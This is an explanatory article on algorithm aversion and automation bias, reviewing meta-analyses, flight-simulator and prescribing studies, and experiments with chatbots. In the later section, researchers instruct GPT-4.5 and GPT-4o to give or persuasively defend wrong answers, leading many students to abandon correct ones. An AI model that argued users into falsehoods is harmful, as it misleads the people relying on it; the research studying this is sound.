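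Whether people seem averse to algorithms also depends on the alternative. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between a model and their own judgment, whereas Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with other people's. Earlier research had found that people move only 30–35% of the way toward other people's advice, because they give too much weight to their own opinion. Someone who does this may seem averse to algorithms when the alternative is their own judgment, even if they would ignore a human adviser just as readily. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and either their own or someone else's, and the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly also used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which reduced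 their accuracy.

The participants who moved 45% of the way toward the algorithm's advice preferred it to advice from people but still used too little of it, so algorithm appreciation did not mean over-reliance in these experiments. When an adviser is one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is usually to give the advice a weight of 50%. An average of hundreds of guesses deserves more weight. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so nearly everyone would have done best to adopt the advice completely.

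### The average across hundreds of studies

Two teams have pooled the experiments that compare people's responses to AI and to humans. Both report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Here, d is positive when people favoured the AI and negative when they favoured the human. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

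Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment. On average, people preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for diagnosing skin cancer because they think a doctor will consider their individual circumstances.

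The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports each combination separately. After the team removed eight extreme results, the averages were:

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seen as more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI not seen as more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

MIT Sloan explains that these categories come from a group of coders, who rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task called for personal treatment. The participants' views may have differed. Results also varied a great deal within each category. In the category most favourable to AI, the team's 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies would still find a slight preference for humans.

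*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. This means that a randomly chosen person responding to a human would be more favourable than one responding to an AI about 56% of the time. In the paper's descriptive statistics, the average was −0.42 for 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. In the later period, people's judgments of competence and performance no longer favoured humans. The newest studies date from 2023, so they cannot show how people respond to the much more capable systems of 2026.

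An average of −0.21 is also little help in predicting any particular case. The 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from −1.20 to 0.78, or from very strong aversion to strong appreciation. The two teams also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was by far the strongest for robots, though they had only 13 results.

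Neither average measures how often people make mistakes. Preferring a human is algorithm aversion only if the algorithm is more accurate. Zehnle and colleagues classed the AI as superior in only 35 of their 440 results, and the average for those was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the AI was inferior, the average was −0.53, but preferring the human was sensible in those cases. The team recorded no performance level for 275 results. Only 67 results measured behaviour, and most of the others concern attitudes and intentions.

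People may also prefer a human for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) notes that resistance to AI can express a principled concern for dignity or control over one's own life. For example, a patient may accept slightly less accurate diagnoses in order to have a doctor who listens.

### Counting both errors in one task

Finding out which error is more common requires giving the same people both right and wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues did this in a 2026 study that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. They limited the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

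Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They had seven or ten seconds to give a first answer. They then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and kept or changed their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

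For their count of errors, Kahn and colleagues used only AI advice and only the easier trials, in which participants could see everything they needed to check it. The percentages they report are shares of all those trials. Since the advice was right about half the time, the shares of right and wrong advice are roughly twice as large:

| | Cadets (516 trials) | Public (1,592 trials) |
|---|---|---|
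| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| As a share of wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| As a share of right advice | about 89% | about 90% |

A separate statistical model in the paper, fitted only to trials with wrong advice, gives almost the same over-reliance rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

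The figures for rejected advice are much less reliable than they look. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. Yet the totals of 516 and 1,592 nearly match the number of easier trials with AI advice that the two groups would have completed, so they appear to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

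A rough correction lowers the cadets' ratio of under-reliance to over-reliance from eleven to one to about three to two. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. If their first answers were equally accurate in the main task, they were wrong at first in about 59 of the 258 or so trials with right advice. They switched in about 29 of those, which leaves about 30 cases of under-reliance, compared with 20 of over-reliance. The public got only 52% right in practice, and the same calculation gives about 300 cases against 143, which lowers their ratio from five to one to about two to one. The timed trials were harder than the practice rounds, so the true numbers of cases of under-reliance may be higher.

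Whether advice came from an AI or a human also made little difference to how often participants switched. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, and members of the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The advice was right half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance. Cadets who were right 77% of the time would therefore have done well to ignore it, though nobody had told them its accuracy.

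The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance is better supported, but its cause is unclear. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, and they suggest that military training helped. However, the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, while the cadets answered in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but that description made almost no difference among the young members of the public.

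The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults, which used the same task. They scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background were slightly averse to AI advice, those with a little more were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

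The evidence for the expert end of that curve is thin, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the knowledge questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also compared different people at a single point in time, so they did not show that people move along the curve as they learn. In the later comparison with cadets, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, but the statistical model allowed only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve.

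Other experiments also suggest that under-reliance is the more common error. People who disagreed with the AI rejected right advice at more than twice the rate at which they followed wrong advice, both in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled and among Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review participants who saw no highlighted words. But they had all answered before seeing the AI's advice, which may have made them reluctant to switch.

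The number of errors also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer who accepts everything makes five errors of over-reliance. A reviewer who catches all five mistakes but rejects a tenth of the correct output makes nine or ten errors of under-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. No single ratio between the two errors would hold across workplaces.

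### Two different comparisons

The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, and the opposite of algorithm aversion is algorithm appreciation. The "opposite extremes" view wrongly pairs over-reliance with algorithm aversion, which researchers identify differently. They identify over-reliance by comparing the advice with the truth, and algorithm aversion by comparing how people treat an algorithm with how they treat a human or how much weight they give their own judgment. The view is right in one respect, since lowering the acceptance threshold reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

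Raees and Papangelis list algorithm aversion as one of several possible reasons for not using a system. Another is people's belief that they can decide well without help, so under-reliance does not necessarily indicate aversion.

Because the comparisons differ, either aversion or appreciation can occur with either over-reliance or under-reliance. In the photograph experiment, people showed algorithm appreciation and under-reliance at once. A manager could show the reverse if she accepted 90% of a trusted colleague's wrong suggestions but only 60% of the wrong suggestions from a more accurate AI. She would be averse to the AI, because she trusts a worse adviser more, but she would still over-rely on the AI by accepting more than half of its wrong suggestions.

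Whether people seem averse to AI also depends on which human the AI is compared with. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect size (d) of −0.27, indicating aversion, when the alternative was a human expert, and 0.01 when it was a non-expert. Switching the comparison to a non-expert removes the aversion but does not change how much of the AI's wrong output people accept.

Kahn and colleagues also reject the idea that the two errors are strict opposites. They argue that someone who trusts AI too much cannot also be averse to it, while someone free of automation bias may or may not be. That holds for a person's general attitude at a given moment, but across a series of cases one person can easily commit both errors, as the invented participant Maya did. Irlenbusch likewise concludes from the experimental evidence that people rely on AI selectively, rather than being generally averse or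 deferential to it.

### Moving from one error to the other

A person's trust may also change with experience. In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported experiments on a visual detection task in which participants rated automated aids more highly than human ones but were more likely to disregard the automated aids. The researchers suggested that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so a machine's mistakes stand out and damage trust unusually badly. Someone with that expectation might accept a system's output unchecked until they notice an error, and then reject too much of it.

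Dietvorst and colleagues' larger airline study, with 1,036 participants, allows a partial test. They asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right:

| Exact forecasts out of 50 | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen no forecasts | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected by people who had seen that forecaster's results | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Actual | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People expected far too much of the model, but they also expected too much of human forecasters, and both expectations were about half as high among those who had seen results. The model and humans differed in the confidence ratings, which were clearly lower among people who had seen the model's errors but only slightly lower among those who had seen human errors. Participants also still believed that the model was more likely than they were to produce a perfect forecast. Even among those who believed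 this, 63% of people who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Disappointment that the model was imperfect can therefore explain only part of the aversion.

These studies compared separate groups, so the researchers didn't observe any individual going from over-trust to aversion. People also don't always reject a system after seeing it make errors. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Jaap Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer system, and continued to do so after seeing the system make mistakes.

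People can also misjudge a machine because they see only some of its results. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a mathematical model of this problem by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of the business school ESMT Berlin. In their example, a machine advises a doctor on whether to perform biopsies, and the doctor learns whether the machine was right only if the biopsy is done.

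If a doctor doubts the machine and dismisses its advice to perform a biopsy, any tumour it correctly detected stays hidden, so the doctor has no reason to doubt it less. A tumour the machine missed also stays hidden if the doctor trusts its advice that no biopsy is needed, which leaves the doctor with no reason to trust it less. In either case, the doctor could learn from performing the biopsy, even when the machine advised against it.

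De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that such a doctor may never find out whether the doctor or the machine is better. Under some conditions, the doctor never either adopts the machine or gives it up, and keeps overruling it from time to time. Under others, the doctor may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better. The same gap in feedback can therefore sustain too little reliance in one doctor and too much in another, even if neither disliked machines to begin with. The proof assumes an idealised decision-maker, and real doctors get some of the missing feedback later, when a patient they sent home returns with a tumour.

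## Why do people accept wrong machine output?

People who never learn how their cases turned out cannot correct misplaced trust in a machine. But people also accept wrong output when the evidence against it is on their screen. Much of what psychologists know about this comes from a series of flight-simulator experiments that began in the 1990s.

### A flight task with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that watched the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

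Half the students had the aid, which announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. These were commission errors, because the students could have seen from the gauges or map that the instructions were wrong. Of the 39 students in this analysis, only one followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly half followed five or six.

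The aid still did more good than harm:

| Average number correct | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 events where the aid was silent | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The totals imply the 6.0, since they appear to give unaided students full marks for the six wrong instructions they never received. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only for the events where the aid failed. Even so, the aided students benefited little from also having accurate instruments, since someone who obeyed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88.

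The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it. On average they thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. This is evidence against over-trust as the explanation, but trust did help to predict which students made the errors. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and those who believed it made them more accurate tended to follow more (0.59).

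### Divided attention

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed much of this behaviour to how people divide their attention. When people have several tasks competing for their attention, they focus on the ones that will go wrong without them and check the automated ones less often. In the flight task, the target drifted away as soon as a student neglected the joystick, but neglecting a gauge usually did no harm because the aid would signal the problem.

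The best experimental support for this account comes from a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Participants did several flight tasks at once while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching far fewer failures than people with the alternating one. When watching the system was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures of either system.

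People see less reason to keep checking a system that performs steadily than one whose performance varies, because each check that finds no error makes the next seem less necessary. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies by Romeo and Conti (2025), describes the paradox that greater accuracy can increase automation bias, because people examine output less critically when they think a system is highly reliable.

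Experts also accept wrong machine output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and a checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots with an automated checklist, 75% followed this advice, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. In a later study by the same group, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in both novices and experts, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

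However, divided attention cannot be the whole cause. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically when they were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when the machine's output was complicated to check. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, medical students used software that warned them about unsafe prescriptions. They missed dangers that the software failed to flag and acted on false alerts. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases made these errors more common, although the researchers had expected both to.

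### Why rare errors get through

Suppose a reviewer handles 300 cases a week with a system that is 99% accurate. The system will get about three of them wrong. If the reviewer has time to check only 30 cases, chosen at random, they will find an error about once every three weeks. In 74% of weeks, every answer they check will be right. With a system that is 90% accurate, only about 4% of weeks would pass without the reviewer finding an error.

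The reviewer of the more accurate system gets very little practice at recognising its mistakes and very little evidence that it makes any. The outcome is still better overall, because fewer than three wrong answers a week go unchecked, compared with 27 for the less accurate system. But a reviewer who finds no mistakes week after week may stop checking.

People also miss rare things even when they are looking for them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of airport baggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%, partly because they gave up the search sooner. Some of this increase is reasonable, because it makes sense to accept output on weaker evidence when errors are rare. The same may happen in clinics. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision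 support* cites a report that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous cases and with uncommon conditions.

### The effort of checking

Checking takes time and thought, and people may skip it when the likely benefit seems too small. Psychologists' "cognitive miser" hypothesis holds that people spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. Unlike competition between tasks, this hypothesis explains why automation bias appears when people have only one task and the output is hard to check.

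The most direct evidence comes from measuring how much people check. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi recorded how long people viewed the information they needed to judge whether a prescription was safe. People with automated alerts spent a smaller share of their time on this information than people without alerts, and when the alerts were wrong, those who checked less made more errors. This correlation doesn't prove that checking less caused the errors, but Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues have since tested the idea by varying how much effort checking took.

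Whether skipping a check is a mistake depends on how long the check takes and how much harm an error would do. If each check takes the reviewer four minutes, finding a single error takes about 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, with the 99% accurate system and about 40 minutes with the 90% accurate one. Seven hours of checking is too long to catch one misfiled invoice, but it is justified if the error is a missed cancer.

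People may be poor judges of when they can safely let a machine save them effort, because the work feels easier whether or not the machine is right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt less mental burden and more confidence, even in cases where they had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

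### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even when it carries no information. In a 1974 demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

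A machine's answer could act as an anchor for someone who sees it before forming a view. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read animals' X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

This result is consistent with anchoring but does not isolate its effect. The radiologists who saw the AI's findings first may have been anchored to them, or the others may have been anchored to their own provisional answers. The AI's findings were also informative, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, so moving toward them was partly reasonable. Anchoring probably contributes to over-reliance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for inattention and effort.

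People also tend to see what they expect. *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards often "remembered" cues that had never appeared but would have fitted their expectations. Navy medical experts had suggested a similar distortion aboard the Vincennes.

### Belief in the machine's superior judgment

People may also accept output because they think a machine's judgment is better than their own. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same and change only its source. Jovchevski and colleagues report a 2024 experiment of this kind by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues. It used a game in which cooperating paid off only if the other player cooperated too. Participants studied a partner's past choices and judged how likely the partner was to cooperate. Some then received advice labelled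 as coming from either an AI or an expert.

Among participants who judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI advised it. The same advice from an expert had no statistically significant effect. These participants had already drawn a conclusion from the evidence, so inattention does not explain why they acted against that conclusion. Some may have followed the AI because they thought it had found a pattern they had missed, though that is not necessarily a good reason.

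The label does not always have this effect. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft-identification task, people switched their answers almost as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI. But people can still believe in a machine's authority after learning of its errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why the aid might err still increased their trust in it.

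### Shared responsibility

People often do less when they share a task, because each feels less responsible for the result. Something similar may happen when the partner is a machine. After the flight task, Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. Of the predictors she measured, agreement correlated most strongly with commission errors (r = 0.66). But students who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they had already done.

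Adding a second person does not necessarily make monitoring more vigilant. In another experiment in the NASA report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The co-pilots were often busy, though, because they also had to solve multiplication problems. Telling students that they must verify the aid's directions made no clear difference either, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each direction. This suggests that the errors did not happen because students didn't know they should check.

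If people relax because they feel less responsible, holding them accountable should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They made students accountable for different aspects of their performance in the same kind of flight task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other aspects, such as speed of response, did not reduce errors in this way. A plausible reason is that people direct their effort at whatever they will have to justify. If so, an employer who judges reviewers by how many cases they clear would be discouraging them from checking.

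Later results are mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on Mosier and colleagues' pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

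Just telling people that they are responsible for a decision seems to achieve little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that it did not help people using an AI tool to choose job candidates. In the first task of *Check the box!*, a personnel-selection experiment, people told they were responsible spent an average of 55 seconds on the detailed information about candidates, compared with 48 seconds for the control group. Those warned that the system could make errors spent 74 seconds.

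Accountability can also lead people to follow a machine's output even when they doubt its accuracy. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think that tools for predicting reoffending were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. Doctors in the United States face similar pressure from NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Those who prescribe against its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences.

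### Mental shortcut or misplaced trust?

These causes fall into two accounts of automation bias, and Jovchevski and colleagues describe the dispute between them. In the first, people use the machine's output, or the lack of an alert, as a mental shortcut instead of searching for evidence. Skitka and colleagues took this view in 2000, after finding that belief in the superior judgment of computers was only weakly related to commission errors. In the second, which Parasuraman and Manzey favoured, the bias results from trusting the machine more than is warranted.

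The accounts differ over what a person does with contrary evidence. Someone taking a shortcut never looks at it, while someone who trusts the machine too much might look and still follow the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues think both happen, and call the first "weak" automation bias and the second "strong". The flight-task results cannot show which kind the students had, because the researchers recorded the students' button presses but not whether they had looked at the gauge first. Klingbeil and colleagues' game is better evidence for the strong kind, because participants stated their own judgment before going against it.

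Neither label applies unless the person could realistically have recognised the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore exclude errors caused by an impossible workload. Their example is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of targets. Analysts reportedly sometimes approved a target after a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not from automation bias.

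People show strong automation bias when they follow a machine against their own assessment because they trust it too much. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however unsure people are of themselves. They are answering the objection that strong automation bias may not exist, because people who lack confidence in their own assessment can rationally defer to a system with a good record. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, but an AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI learned from data with too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been right.

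The example shows that low confidence does not always justify deferring to the AI. Deferring is unjustified here because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the AI about this applicant. Without such a reason, an unsure officer still does best to follow the more accurate system.

### Is it wrong when the output is right?

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the wrong lies in how the person decides, which implies that a correct result does not remove it. They regard weak automation bias as a form of negligence when the stakes are high. A doctor who signs a machine's prescription without the check the situation demands exposes the patient to avoidable risk, even if the prescription is correct.

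Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong automation bias because it compromises a person's autonomy and their duty to exercise judgment. People who act on a machine's answer while still believing the evidence against it hold inconsistent beliefs, and the habit of deferring may weaken their ability to revise their beliefs. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that these two arguments cover only some cases, or hold only under certain conditions. They put more weight on a third argument, that over-trust gradually stops people from seeing themselves as legitimate decision-makers. The duty to exercise judgment matters because an institution that puts a person in charge of a grave decision expects that person to make it.

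This position is in tension with how they identify the bias. When they discuss a study of pathologists who abandoned their own estimates for an AI's, they count a switch as automation bias only if it made the answer worse. But the pathologists who switched to a better answer had deferred in the same way. If deference itself is wrong, those switches should count too. If they don't, the outcome matters more than the argument about autonomy allows.

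Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people at a task that they cannot check at all or cannot check in a reasonable amount of time.

A broader defence is that attention is limited, so a sensible person will leave some output unchecked. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a machine's failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show that people check too little, a researcher must work out how often they should have checked. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may even stop tracking a system's reliability and rely on their earlier impression of it, weighing the effort of getting new information against its usefulness.

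This defence is stronger for the omission errors in the flight task than for the commission errors. To catch an event that the aid failed to announce, a student had to keep watching the gauges and map, which took attention away from the joystick. A student could catch a wrong instruction with just a glance at the relevant gauge or the map after the aid gave it. Students with the aid also tracked the target no better than students without it, so any attention they saved by not checking did not measurably improve their tracking.

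## What changes when the output is fluent text?

The computer aid in the flight task could announce only a fixed set of events, and a student could check each announcement against a gauge or the map. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer to almost any question. Its users can't learn a single accuracy rate for it, because the same model may be excellent at algebra and very poor on the details of an obscure film.

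Unlike most warning lights and risk scores, a chatbot's answer often comes with an explanation, which tends to support the answer even when the answer is wrong. Someone who judges the answer by its explanation is therefore only checking one part of the model's output against another. Tone is little help either, since invented facts can be worded as confidently as true ones.

### What readers can tell from the wording

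When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Its answers are more often right when the chosen option has a high probability, but readers don't see these probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information people get from the text. They showed 122 US residents answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right.

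On the multiple-choice questions, readers greatly overestimated how often the models were right, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Converted to d′, the measure of discrimination, that is roughly 1 for the models' probabilities and 0.3 for the readers' estimates.

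In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. Readers had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure". They had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34.

Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording to the model's internal probability, by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. Readers then judged the answers' reliability better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When readers chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right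 on 39% of the same questions.

These models are now old, and the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50–63% of those questions. People reading a more accurate model's answers would have less reason to doubt them.

Text can also persuade people to give up an answer they already have. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 420 psychology students in the third of its four experiments. The students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then received advice on five of them. The last of the five was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to be persuasive, always advised the wrong answer.

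After a conversation of up to five minutes with a chatbot instructed to defend a wrong answer, 42% of students gave up their correct answer. Only 17% did so after a one-line message that gave the same wrong answer without reasons. Part of the gap may be due to labeling, because the message came from "an experimental AI assistant", while the instructions for the conversation mentioned only "an advisor". Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to defend falsehoods, so the 42% shows how persuasive a chatbot's arguments can be rather than their usual effect.

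### An optional chatbot that is often wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) is the largest test of how people use a chatbot while reasoning. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

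Each participant attempted seven puzzles. Those with AI could ask GPT-4o anything in a chat window before typing their own answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification either way.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles for which they never opened it.

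The 79.8% overstates the harm, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answers that people tend to give unaided. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, the fall of 14 points comes entirely from the 53% of cases in which they opened it. It would then have turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those cases. In most of the other cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have failed the puzzle anyway.

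Access to the chatbot also helped people overall. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with it solved about 51%, five percentage points more than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. At these rates, a chatbot that was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles would have raised people's scores. Confidence rose from 65% to 77%, more than accuracy did, and was not measurably lower among people for whom the chatbot was wrong more often.

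Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of those cases as surrender. But they did not ask participants to answer before consulting the chatbot, so the count includes people who had already reached the same wrong answer themselves.

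People who reported greater trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) followed fewer of them.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The third offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which provides the comparison without AI. The table's last two columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice.

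| Puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 30 seconds | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| No reward or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Reward and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but did not make them more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed 75% of the wrong answers with unlimited time and 72% with the time limit. When the chatbot was correct, its regular users did better in 30 seconds than people without it did in unlimited time. These users had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have differed from the other participants in other ways.

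Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. People who received them rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%). Their d′ was about 1.2, against 0.3 in the control group, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more sceptical. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered.

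Even so, they followed 58% of the wrong answers, and the chatbot's errors hurt them more than they hurt the control group. Among all participants, the errors lowered the share of puzzles solved from 64% to 46% with rewards and feedback, and from 42% to 31% without them, because people who were trying harder had more right answers to lose. Overall, the group with rewards and feedback did about as well with a chatbot that was wrong half the time (63%) as without one (64%).

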